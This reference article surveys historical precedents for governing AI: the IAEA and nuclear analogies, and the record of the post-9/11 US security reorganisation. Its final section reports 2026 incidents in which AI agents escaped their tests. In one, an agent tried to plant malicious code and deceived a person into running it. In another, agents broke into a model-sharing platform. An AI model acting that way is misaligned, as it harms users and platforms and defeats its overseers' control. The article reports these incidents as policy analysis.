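# Historical models for governing AI: the post-9/11 reorganisation, the IAEA and other precedents

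## Why are older institutions used as models for governing AI?

AI governance means deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence (AI), under which rules, and who checks that they follow them. Few institutions exist for this purpose, and they are young, so people who design new ones tend to base their arguments on institutions in other fields. An institutional precedent is an institution they use as a model or a warning.

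Two precedents have drawn particular attention, and they tend to lead to different proposals for AI. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. People who use it as a model usually propose an international body that many states must agree to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress merged 22 existing agencies into a Department of Homeland Security and later put a new director over the intelligence agencies. Proposals based on this reorganisation usually have one national government acting on its own authority, with security officials in the lead.

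The IAEA comparison entered mainstream politics in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people (*Governance of superintelligence*, 2023). On 12 June, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, told reporters that he would favour such an agency (Xinhua, *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body*, 2023). He liked the IAEA because it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, and added that only member states could create a counterpart for AI (United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). In April 2025, DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also wanted an overseer like the IAEA,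 alongside a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, made the 9/11 comparison more recently. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, published in the Oman Observer in August 2026, she likened that summer's accidents with AI systems to the intelligence warnings of the summer of 2001. She called for a weekly council of AI companies and security officials, which she wrote would need no "wholesale reorganisation of government". She therefore accepts the diagnosis that nobody put the 2001 warnings together, but doesn't propose most of the reorganisation that followed the attacks.

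People also change which precedents they cite. By July 2026, Hassabis was proposing an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that oversees Wall Street brokers under government supervision, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block unsafe models. Axios observed that the two men differed mainly over who should hold the authority, and their choices of precedent reflect that difference. Two months later, the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed an international AI institution, which Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

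Older institutions appeal partly because governments have had to improvise in governing AI. Axios reports that the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026 with an export-control order, and that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. A precedent fills such a gap with little effort. The phrase "an IAEA for AI" takes the place of many pages of institutional design because listeners already have a rough picture of inspectors and a treaty, and are reminded that rival governments once agreed to something similar.

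### What is different about AI

Whether older institutions are good models for governing AI depends on some facts about the technology. An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by running an enormous computation over data and adjusting the weights until the model does its tasks well. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

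Private firms lead AI development. States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas a few technology giants hold the computing power for the most advanced AI, as Perrigo (2025) points out in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Guterres complained in 2023 that states and international organisations struggled to match the technical knowledge of the big platforms. An overseer of AI would probably have to hire or borrow its experts from the companies it oversees.

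AI models are also general-purpose, like electricity. Hassabis told Perrigo that a system for finding cures could find toxins if its goal were inverted. A regulator therefore cannot simply ban dangerous models and allow harmless ones, because the same model can be both.

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. Their processing power is called compute, which engineers measure in operations, or FLOP. Chips matter to governance because they are physical objects that an inspector could in principle count. The OpenAI founders based much of their hope for an international authority on this point, writing that tracking compute and energy use might make one workable.

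Model weights, unlike chips or enriched uranium, can be copied at little cost, even though training is expensive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Once they do, Hassabis told Perrigo, "the whole world can use it for anything". Later inspections cannot recover the copies.

Finally, AI capabilities change within months. Hassabis told Axios in July 2026 that within 18 months, dangerous cyber capabilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones could be in openly available models that no government controls. The forecast comes from the head of a company that competes with the publishers of open models, though he said his own industry's closed models would bring risks too. Even if it takes twice as long, three years is a short time to pass legislation and a very short time to negotiate a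 treaty.

### How an argument from precedent works

An argument from precedent has a source case, whose history people know, and a target case, about which they must decide. The person making the argument names features the two cases share and concludes that what worked or failed in the source will do the same in the target.

OpenAI's founders compare superintelligence to nuclear energy. They argue that both pose a danger so large that society cannot wait for an accident before it acts, and that both depend on an input outsiders can track. They conclude that an international authority should have the power to inspect the largest projects. This argument rests on the usually unstated assumption that these shared features are what made the IAEA work. A feature of an institution transfers to AI only if the conditions that made it work in its original setting also hold for AI. The size of the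 danger may explain why governments wanted a nuclear agency, but it does not explain why inspectors were able to find anything, which depended more on the properties of uranium.

Arguments from older institutions can fail in several ways. A similarity may be real but have no bearing on whether the institution's approach would work for AI, as with the size of the danger just mentioned. A difference may stop the approach from working, as when a scheme depends on tracking a scarce material but AI models can be copied. People may also remember the institution as more successful than it was.

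The lesson people draw from nuclear history sometimes depends on which episode they choose. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, which suggests that great powers will not give up a decisive technology. But the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, won wide acceptance, which suggests that most states will accept inspection.

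Easterly's argument has a different weakness, which is hindsight. Besides the missed signals of 2001, she cites the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the signs of bad mortgage lending before 2008, and the studies that predicted a tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant. All of her examples ended in disaster. Because she includes no false alarms, the examples can't show how often such warnings turn out to be right. She grants that not every warning calls for drastic action. A modest precaution can be worth taking even if most alarms are false, but her examples alone don't justify more than that.

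### Checking an analogy

The standard advice on using historical parallels comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history. They ask decision-makers to start by writing down what they know about the present case, what is unclear, and what they merely presume. The officials then list how each historical parallel that comes to mind resembles the present case and how it differs, before they discuss what to do.

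One of the book's cases is a false alarm from early 1976, when a soldier died of a new influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one that experts then linked to the 1918 pandemic. With 1918 in mind, the Ford administration set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government halted the programme over reports of a paralysing side effect, and no pandemic followed. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included antibiotics, which doctors did not have in 1918, and the fact that the new virus had not spread beyond the base.

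The same exercise is useful for AI, especially the column for what people presume. After Hiroshima, people knew that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. But Hassabis told Perrigo in 2025 that eminent researchers disagreed about whether advanced AI will slip out of human control, and that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk. People who propose an international agency treat a very large danger as common to both cases. The danger from AI may be that large, but on Neustadt and May's sheet it would go under "unclear".

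In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how the Johnson administration decided to fight a ground war in Vietnam in 1965. He found that historical analogies shaped officials' decisions, whereas sceptics had supposed that politicians decide on other grounds and use history only to justify their choices afterwards. Officials used analogies to judge what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake, and which options would succeed, were morally right or were dangerous. The Korean War had the most influence. It made intervention look both necessary and winnable, but it also led Johnson to avoid the heaviest bombing, for fear that China would enter the war as it had in 1950.

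He also found that the officials used analogies badly. They picked cases for their surface resemblance and held on to them when colleagues objected. George Ball, the under secretary of state, explained in writing how South Vietnam differed from South Korea, which had had a stable government, a United Nations mandate and an open invasion to repel. His objections did not change the decision. One administration's war is weak evidence about leaders in general, but it suggests that the first analogy leaders choose matters a good deal, since later corrections may come too late.

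### What scholars take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose is insight into AI risks or governance. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", then followed up the reference lists of what she found. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military uses of AI.

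These works fall into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a transformative technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign in the late 1930s to keep fission research secret, which had at best limited success. Others cover international security and strategy. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers refrain from racing for dominance because each could sabotage the other's computing centres. A third group covers international institutions and agreements. The IAEA comes up constantly in this work, and the hardest problem is verification, which means checking compliance without relying on trust. The newest studies cover domestic safety regulation. They examine nuclear power regulators, often alongside aviation authorities, for lessons on licensing, liability and accident reporting, and Hatz finds this group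 fairly optimistic.

Her main finding is that many writers use the comparison with nuclear technology without proposing to copy a nuclear institution. They borrow terms such as deterrence and stability to say exactly how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. They also look for warnings. Toby Ord, for example, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to gain time for last-minute safety work. And they use the history to widen the range of options that people will discuss. In the 1940s serious figures put plans for international control of atomic energy to presidents and prime ministers, so a similar plan for AI is at least not absurd. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. The differences may even make a warning more useful, because people can learn from working out why a successful nuclear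 policy would fail for AI.

Hatz offers this as a reply to critics who say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. The critics have a substantial case. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is used throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, and companies matter far more than they did in 1945. Experts also disagree about the danger of AI, and the technology is developing quickly and unpredictably.

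Hatz's reply holds for scholars who use the analogy as she describes. Such uses may be less common than her sample suggests, because her selection rules favour authors who already thought that nuclear history had something to teach. A critic who found no lesson in it and recommended nothing would have been excluded. The analogy's vocabulary can also do harm, if Khong is right that an analogy defines the situation before anyone weighs the options. For example, Hatz reports that scholars mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a weapon system, yet popular discussion still uses it.

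The reply also does not apply to Støre and the OpenAI founders, who did more than borrow a vocabulary. They proposed an institution with certain powers and compared it to the IAEA, so the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter, though not equally. AI's many civilian uses do not prevent a count of chips, and one study in Hatz's review, by Mauricio Baker, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if it concentrated on hardware. The ease of copying weights is a more serious difference because it threatens the hardware approach too, since a state that never bought the chips can still run the model. The objection that "the domains differ" is therefore too general to decide anything, and the particular differences have to be examined.

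Even careful use of the nuclear precedent is limited because there has been only one nuclear age. Nobody can rerun the decades since 1957 without the IAEA, so nobody can measure how many more states would have built the bomb. Hatz cites Ord on the missing counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe on the risk of reasoning from a single case whose record may be biased. She adds that the favoured comparison has moved from the discovery years of the 1940s towards the later period of the IAEA and the NPT, and may keep shifting faster than researchers can publish.

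### Five questions for any precedent

A precedent can still be useful on these terms if one asks the same questions of each. The test below is original to this reference, but it adopts Neustadt and May's practice of listing differences. It applies that practice to the points where the conditions an institution needs to work are most likely to be visible.

1. What problem did its founders build it for? The nuclear analogy alone covers several problems, among them stopping the spread of weapons, keeping reactors safe and deterring a rival. An institution that handles one of these may be no use for another, and the same goes for the various dangers that people group together under AI.

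2. What could it count, inspect or withhold? An overseer needs a grip on something. For nuclear agencies it was mainly material and sites. For AI the candidates are chips, access to a market, and the models themselves before release. Hassabis's standards body would see new models up to 30 days before the public does.

3. Who had to consent, and what did they get? In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to a Soviet belief that it would fix American dominance in place, and the later success of the NPT to a point at which both superpowers gained from limiting the spread of weapons. The Nordic proposal of September 2026 already faces this difficulty. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) counted 22 signatories, among them Germany, Spain and the European Commission, but not the United States or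 China, nor Britain, France or Italy.

4. What happened when someone refused? Any inspectorate looks effective while everybody cooperates. Several of the scholars whom Hatz reviews point to the IAEA's troubles with enforcement. Hassabis's plan would begin with voluntary testing and could later bar an untested frontier model from the American market, which is a penalty that a company would feel and a foreign government might not.

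5. How long did it take, and how did it go wrong? Delay and failure belong together here, since founders in a hurry may leave faults for their successors to repair. The IAEA came into being twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took force thirteen years after that. Hassabis wants his body at work before the end of 2026. In November of that year Guterres asked governments for a global framework on AI risks within twelve months, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

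## What did the United States reorganise after 9/11, and did it work?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people. Over the next three years, the government's response included the merged department, the new intelligence director and wider powers for investigators. People who cite "the response to 9/11" as a model may mean any of these measures, whose records differ a good deal.

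### What the 9/11 Commission found

The standard account of what went wrong comes from the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States (the 9/11 Commission), a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats that published its report in July 2004. The commission found that officials had held several pieces of information about the hijackers and their methods, but nobody had put them together.

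In January 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tracked a group of al-Qaeda suspects to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The group included Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who were later on the plane that hit the Pentagon. CIA officers learned that al-Mihdhar had a visa for the United States, and in March they learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put either name on the government's terrorist watchlist until late August 2001. By then both men had lived in San Diego under their own names. When the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began to look for them, it gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and headquarters kept a more experienced criminal investigator out of it.

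In the other case, an agent in the FBI's Phoenix office wrote to headquarters on 10 July 2001 that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He proposed that the FBI list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa data on applicants. No manager at headquarters read the memo before the attacks, and nobody sent it outside the FBI.

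Agencies failed to share information partly for legal reasons. Rules from 1995 governed what intelligence investigators could pass to criminal investigators, and officials interpreted them as much stricter than they were. The FBI also rewarded agents for building criminal cases, which gave them little reason to circulate a hunch about flight schools.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes a later remark by Thomas Kean, who chaired the Commission, that most of its members felt the attack would have been prevented if the agencies had been talking to each other. In its own report, however, the Commission said that the author of the Phoenix memo had been thinking of bombs on aircraft rather than suicide pilots, and that it did not believe prompt action on his proposals would have uncovered the plot. The case of the two operatives is stronger evidence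 for the members' view, because the government had their names.

A rival diagnosis is that the warnings reached the top and leaders did too little about them. The sociologist Charles Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, says that President George W. Bush's national security team met formally nearly 100 times in the months before the attacks and discussed terrorism at only two of those meetings. He contrasts this with late 1999, when the Clinton White House feared an attack at the millennium and put airports and border guards on alert, and one terrorist was caught. The contrast is weaker than he makes it, since he elsewhere describes what seems to be the same arrest as almost accidental. But Bruce Hoffman's testimony to the House committee, *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (2026), makes a similar point with less hostility to one administration. Hoffman notes that the August 2001 presidential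 briefing about bin Laden wanting to strike the United States was the thirty-sixth such warning that year.

How much a reorganisation could achieve depends on which diagnosis is right. If the failure was in sharing information, new institutions can help by getting a name from the CIA's files to a border inspector. If the failure was in responding to warnings, they can't make a president treat the thirty-sixth differently from the thirty-fifth.

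### What the government changed

The main measures fall into a short list, with the legal form of each and what it did to existing agencies.

| Measure | Date and legal form | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| White House Office of Homeland Security | October 2001, executive order | Coordinated agencies |
| USA PATRIOT Act | October 2001, act of Congress | Added powers |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | November 2001, act of Congress | Created an agency with new duties |
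| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | November 2002, act of Congress | Merged 22 agencies |
| National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | August 2004, executive order; December 2004, act of Congress | Pooled intelligence and coordinated planning |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | December 2004, act of Congress | Coordinated the intelligence agencies |

The White House office came first because it needed no vote in Congress. Bush set it up within a month of the attacks and appointed Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, to run it with a professional staff of about fifty. Ridge could convene agencies and press them to cooperate, but they kept their own budgets and chains of command.

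Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, within seven weeks of the attacks. The Act widened the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records from companies without a judge's approval. It also loosened the legal conditions that had discouraged intelligence and criminal investigators from working together. This removed the legal barrier that had hampered the search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, without moving any agency to a new department. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the country.

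Before 9/11, airlines paid private contractors to screen passengers and baggage at airports. Congress gave the job to the new TSA with a one-year deadline, and by then federal screeners were working in nearly all the country's commercial airports. This was the most concrete part of the response because it made one agency responsible for a single task that addressed a known weakness.

DHS was a far larger undertaking. It took in the Customs Service, the immigration and border agencies, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the TSA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), along with bodies that had little to do with terrorism, such as an animal disease laboratory on Plum Island. Estimates of its initial workforce usually range from 170,000 to 180,000. Bush signed the law on 25 November 2002 and, Perrow reports, gave the department four months to open. It started in the basement of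 a Navy building, where some offices had no telephones for weeks, and it inherited 650 computer systems.

The government reorganised the intelligence agencies only after the Commission reported. The Commission recommended a national intelligence director with authority over the budgets and senior appointments of all fifteen agencies, and a counterterrorism centre that would both analyse threats and plan operations. Bush created the centre by executive order about a month later, building it on a smaller unit from the previous year, and Congress wrote both the centre and the director's post into law in December 2004. The centre's task was to analyse and integrate everything the government knew about terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism, which stayed with the FBI. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the centre never took on the full operational role the Commission had proposed.

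### Coordination or merger

Ridge's office and DHS were competing solutions to the same problem. Perrow, drawing on the political scientist Charles Wise, describes three designs the government could have used. In the first, a presidential assistant coordinates the agencies under an executive order. In the second, Congress creates the coordinator's office by law, which gives it a firmer legal basis but means the president shares control of it with Congress. The third moves the agencies themselves into a new department.

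Perrow preferred the White House office. He argues that coordination differs from central control, and that coordination is what failed before 9/11. Leaders can run a small, uniform organisation by giving orders, but not a very large one with dozens of unrelated skills. There they do better to make their intentions clear, check that units share information, and leave the rest to people who know the work. Richard Clarke, who had run counterterrorism in the White House, agreed that such an office could succeed, and warned that reorganising would set domestic security back for years. The departments of Energy and Transportation, both products of smaller mergers, had taken years to settle.

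Perrow concedes that the design works only as long as the president cares about it. An assistant without a budget has to rely on the president's authority whenever an agency refuses a request, and Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff. Meanwhile, officials cut the FBI's emergency request for counterterrorism money from $1.5 billion to $531 million. By the middle of 2002, the office had achieved little.

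Congress had its own reasons to prefer a department. Ridge was an adviser whom the Senate had not confirmed, and legislators controlled neither his powers nor his budget. With a department, the Senate would confirm the secretary, and Congress would set the department's powers and budget. Most committees would also remain, since each could continue to oversee its agencies after they moved. A federal advisory panel under James Gilmore had recommended a coordinator established by law and one powerful oversight committee in each house, but committee chairs did not want to give up their jurisdictions. Merging agencies into a department, as another commission had proposed before the attacks, threatened those jurisdictions less.

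Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, led the effort to pass a bill creating the department. Bush resisted for months, then proposed a version in June 2002 that included even more agencies. According to Clarke, the White House expected to lose and did not want the main law passed in response to 9/11 to carry the name of Lieberman, who had run for vice-president against Bush's ticket in 2000.

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), think this explains too little, because a president who merely wanted to avoid defeat could have accepted Lieberman's bill or a smaller one. They argue that the administration saw a way to weaken parts of the government it had never much liked. It could move an agency with environmental or welfare duties into a security department, give it new security work, and promise that the whole reorganisation would cost nothing extra. The agency would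 then have to divert staff and money from its old work to the new, without anyone having to vote to repeal the old duties.

Cohen and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its own aides had identified security risks in the merger. Legislators and agency staff said at the time that older duties would suffer. The White House also considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which is hard to explain on security grounds alone. This is evidence of conduct rather than intent, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how far the president and his advisers planned the result. The promise of no new spending may also have been an ordinary way to get a large bill through Congress. The design would squeeze older duties whether or not anyone intended it.

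### What happened inside the merged department

The Coast Guard gives some idea of how far security work displaced other duties. On the busy Ohio River at Pittsburgh, security rose from a tenth of its activity to half, according to figures that Perrow collected. Nationally, its effort against drug smuggling fell by 60 per cent after 9/11, and the time it spent on fishing enforcement fell by 38 per cent. These changes are measured from the attacks, not from the merger, so some of them would have happened without it. After nearly 3,000 deaths, a country may reasonably want its coastguard to watch harbours rather than fishing boats. But Perrow complains that Congress and the president never decided to reduce fisheries enforcement, which fell because they added a security duty without adding enough money.

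FEMA is the better-known case. In 2002 the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, warned that inside the new department FEMA would get better at responding to terrorism and worse at responding to natural disasters, because attention would drift away from them. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, and the federal response was slow and disorganised. Later inquiries found that substantial funds had moved from natural disasters to terrorism. Because Brookings made its forecast before the hurricane, it counts for more than criticism made with hindsight.

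The evidence does not prove that the merger caused FEMA's failure. Inexperienced political appointees were running FEMA, which could have happened at an independent agency too, and FEMA was independent when it handled Hurricane Andrew badly in 1992. Perrow says only that absorption into DHS, the emphasis on terrorism and the administration's inattention plausibly account for much of the failure. Congress evidently thought the structure mattered. In 2006 it returned disaster preparedness to FEMA and restricted DHS's power to remove FEMA's functions, though it left FEMA inside DHS.

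The merger did have some merit. Before 2003, a traveller arriving in the United States could meet customs inspectors from the Treasury, immigration inspectors from Justice, and food and plant inspectors from Agriculture. Putting them under one management removed a source of confusion. Perrow accepts that border and airline security improved but argues that officials could have made the same improvements without reorganising. That is probably right for cockpit doors and immigration checks, but less convincing for the inspectors at ports of entry, where divided command was part of the problem.

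Congress reorganised the executive branch but largely kept its own committee structure. Before the attacks, the Gilmore panel had counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some responsibility for combating terrorism, and dozens of committees kept authority over the agencies that moved into the department. In the department's first year, Ridge and his senior staff testified 160 times, and officials gave more than 1,300 briefings, each taking a day or two to prepare. Congress did not adopt the Commission's recommendation for a joint House and Senate intelligence committee, the Indian news agency IANS reports in *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026).

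Legislators also influenced where the money went. Under the formula for an early round of about $13 billion in grants, 40 per cent went to the states in equal shares, regardless of population or risk. Wyoming received $61 per resident, New York $25 and California $14. In December 2004 the department moved partly towards funding by risk, and New York City's grant rose from $47 million to $208 million.

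The department has had a reputation for poor management for most of its existence. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, put it on their list of high-risk programmes within a year of its creation. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that ranks federal workplaces from staff surveys, placed DHS last among the large agencies for most of the 2010s. Low morale makes experienced people harder to keep, but it does not show that an agency fails to stop terrorists, and some DHS jobs, such as airport screening, would be tedious however the department was organised. Stephen Flynn, a homeland security scholar, told Northeastern Global News that the department spent more on new technology than on training and education, and that neither the White House nor Congress made a strong start a priority.

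Putting many tasks in one department also lets a dispute over one of them disrupt the others. In early 2026 the Department of Homeland Security went without regular funding for 76 days, the longest such shutdown in American history. The Cipher Brief's *DHS Has Become Central to American Strategy* (2026), an opinion article, attributes this to the fact that disputes over the department's most divisive missions can hold up its whole budget. Airport screeners and Coast Guard crews missed pay, and FEMA's preparedness and recovery work slowed. The deal that ended the shutdown funded most of the department but left out immigration enforcement. If these agencies had still belonged to separate departments, a dispute over immigration would have been less likely to delay FEMA's work.

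### Did the intelligence agencies start to share?

The merger that created DHS left out the CIA and the FBI, the two organisations at the centre of the Commission's cases. Perrow wrote in 2006 that most commentators saw the failure to connect the department with the intelligence agencies as its biggest failing. The department got one FBI office, which dealt with infrastructure, and seats on some coordinating committees. It could ask other agencies for intelligence but had no assurance of receiving any. The administration announced that it would transfer 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office, but 22 joined. Some federal and state agencies learned of DHS's terrorism alerts from CNN.

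The department's sponsors would probably have lost a political fight to move the FBI or the CIA into it. Perrow cites the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that presidents protect intelligence agencies because they control them more closely than domestic ones. The Pentagon, which held much of the intelligence budget, later fought the Commission's plan for a strong intelligence director. Congress created the post but gave it vaguer powers than the Commission had wanted. In late 2005, Perrow expected the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI to keep much of their autonomy.

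His pessimism drew on Thomas Hammond's more general work on why intelligence is so hard to reorganise. One structure may be good for collecting information and another for combining it. Acting quickly on a lead may reveal the source and end the chance to find other suspects. The FBI and the CIA have long quarrelled over this, because the FBI wants to make arrests and the CIA wants to keep watching. A structure suited to dealing with terrorist networks may also be poorly suited to dealing with hostile states. If Hammond is right, no design removes these conflicts, and each reform favours one side of them.

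Some of Perrow's forecast now looks wrong. He wrote when the director's office was about a year old, and he himself cites research that business mergers take five to seven years to work. Twenty years later, Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called the counterterrorism centre and the director's office the two biggest successes of the period, in an interview for Gingrich 360's *America Can't Afford Another Failure of Imagination* (2026). John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, told the committee that sharing information had made the government much better at identifying and disrupting threats, according to IANS in *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is 'fraying'* (2026). Both men come from institutions with a stake in the reforms, but they describe daily practice that an outsider like Perrow could hardly have seen in 2006.

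The centre also had one very public failure. On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a bomb in his underwear on a flight to Detroit. The bomb did not go off properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and other agencies held fragments of information that also suggested a threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee later listed fourteen failures in the system and found that the centre was not organised adequately for its job. This time the agencies had shared many of the reports, but analysts did not connect them. Sharing had created a new difficulty, because analysts now had to pick out the few related items from everything they received.

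### No second 9/11

The United States has not suffered another attack on anything like the scale of 9/11. IANS quotes Hoffman calling this a "towering achievement" and proof of the importance of the Commission's recommendations. In the summary of his testimony, Hoffman also warns that this record does not mean the system is infallible, and says that budget cuts and departures are weakening it.

The absence of another terrorist attack as large as 9/11 is weak evidence that the reorganisation worked, because the country had never had one that large before 2001 either. Much else also changed at the same time. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and passengers learned that a hijacking might end in a crash and became likely to fight back. American forces drove al-Qaeda out of its bases in Afghanistan, and foreign police services arrested many of its members. Perrow adds that al-Qaeda may have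 had other priorities, above all getting foreign troops out of Muslim countries, and that the FBI had admitted in a secret memo that it had no evidence of al-Qaeda cells in the United States.

Better evidence would come from studying individual plots to see which agency held the first clue, how that clue reached the people who acted on it, and whether it could have reached them in 2000. Officials keep much of that material secret. The material they have released is consistent with the view that sharing information helped, but it does not show how much, and it provides little support for the DHS merger in particular. Perrow believed in 2006 that the country was somewhat safer, but he attributed most of the improvement to work outside the department.

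### The verdicts of 2026

The twenty-fifth anniversary of 9/11 prompted assessments of the institutions, several by people who had run them. Alejandro Mayorkas, who led DHS under President Biden, gave the most favourable one. In the Harvard Gazette's *Has Homeland Security kept up with its mission?* (2026), he said the country was safer than in 2001 and the department's structure remained effective against terrorism. He credited better coordination within the department, which by then employed more than 250,000 people. He would move some grant programmes out of FEMA and give the department's cybersecurity agency more authority, but saw no need for wholesale restructuring.

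Jeh Johnson, who held the same office under President Obama, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Homeland Security 25 Years Later*, Johnson (2026) argues that the department Congress built was flawed from the start, is now outdated and should be rebuilt. Former secretaries have an interest in defending the department they ran, which makes Johnson's criticism more telling than Mayorkas's praise. Recent events also influenced his view. Earlier in the year he had called immigration enforcement under the Trump administration "toxic", according to Harvard Magazine's *Former Homeland Security Chief Says ICE and CBP Have "Lost Their Way"* (2026).

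Paul Rosenzweig (2026), in *The Changing Face of the Department of Homeland Security*, also wants at least a wholesale restructuring, but for a different reason. He thinks nearly every change to the department was sensible when officials made it, except perhaps the recent focus on immigration. Together, the changes have taken it far from its original purpose. Conservatives now fear its attention to domestic dissent and liberals fear an internal security force, so almost nobody supports it, according to the summary of his Lawfare article. Johnson's criticism implies that Congress might have avoided the trouble with a better design in 2002. The problem Rosenzweig describes is harder to prevent by design, because any department with such broad powers will outlast the emergency that produced it, and later governments will choose what to use it for.

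The House Intelligence Committee's bipartisan review of August 2026 covers the intelligence reforms and is much more favourable to them than Johnson and Rosenzweig are to DHS. The committee's summary, *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (Lesley Byers, 2026), credits the reforms with transforming counterterrorism. But the committee also found that the intelligence agencies spent nearly twenty years concentrating on terrorism at the expense of hostile states, and that they never extended the habit of working together to other fields such as counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies. Hammond had predicted roughly this difficulty for a structure built around one kind of threat.

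The committee also found that old recommendations had not been fully carried out. The Commission had asked for a biometric system, using data such as fingerprints, to record foreigners as they enter and leave the country. In 2026, exit checks were almost complete at airports but unfinished at seaports and land borders, Biometric Update reports in *US House intelligence report urges CBP to use land border biometrics* (2026).

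## Which lessons of the 9/11 response fit AI?

In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke out of their tests at several companies, and public figures began to compare these incidents with the intelligence warnings of 2001. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told NBC that evidence of AI acting on its own deserved to be taken as seriously as those warnings did, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026). Jen Easterly, who worked in the White House from 2002 to 2004 while the government was building its new security institutions, made the most developed case and included a specific proposal.

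### Easterly's council

In the Oman Observer, Easterly borrows the phrase "blinking red" from George Tenet, the CIA director in 2001, who used it to describe the warning systems that summer. Her examples of warning signs in AI are an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, inventing identities to trick a person into running it, and a swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither incident did serious harm, which she thinks is why people find them easy to dismiss.

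She wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the main laboratories would meet the most senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including what the intelligence agencies know about Chinese models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals is, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the likeliest scenarios, the evidence for and against them, what is not known, and concrete steps to take. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president.

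Easterly says this needs no new agency or statute. Her evidence is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which her agency ran. Technology companies, including AI laboratories, used it to share sensitive threat information with officials. She admits it was imperfect and lacked a regular rhythm and any guarantee that somebody would act. As the agency's former head, she is not a neutral judge of how well the collaborative worked, but it does show that competitors will share some information when the government asks.

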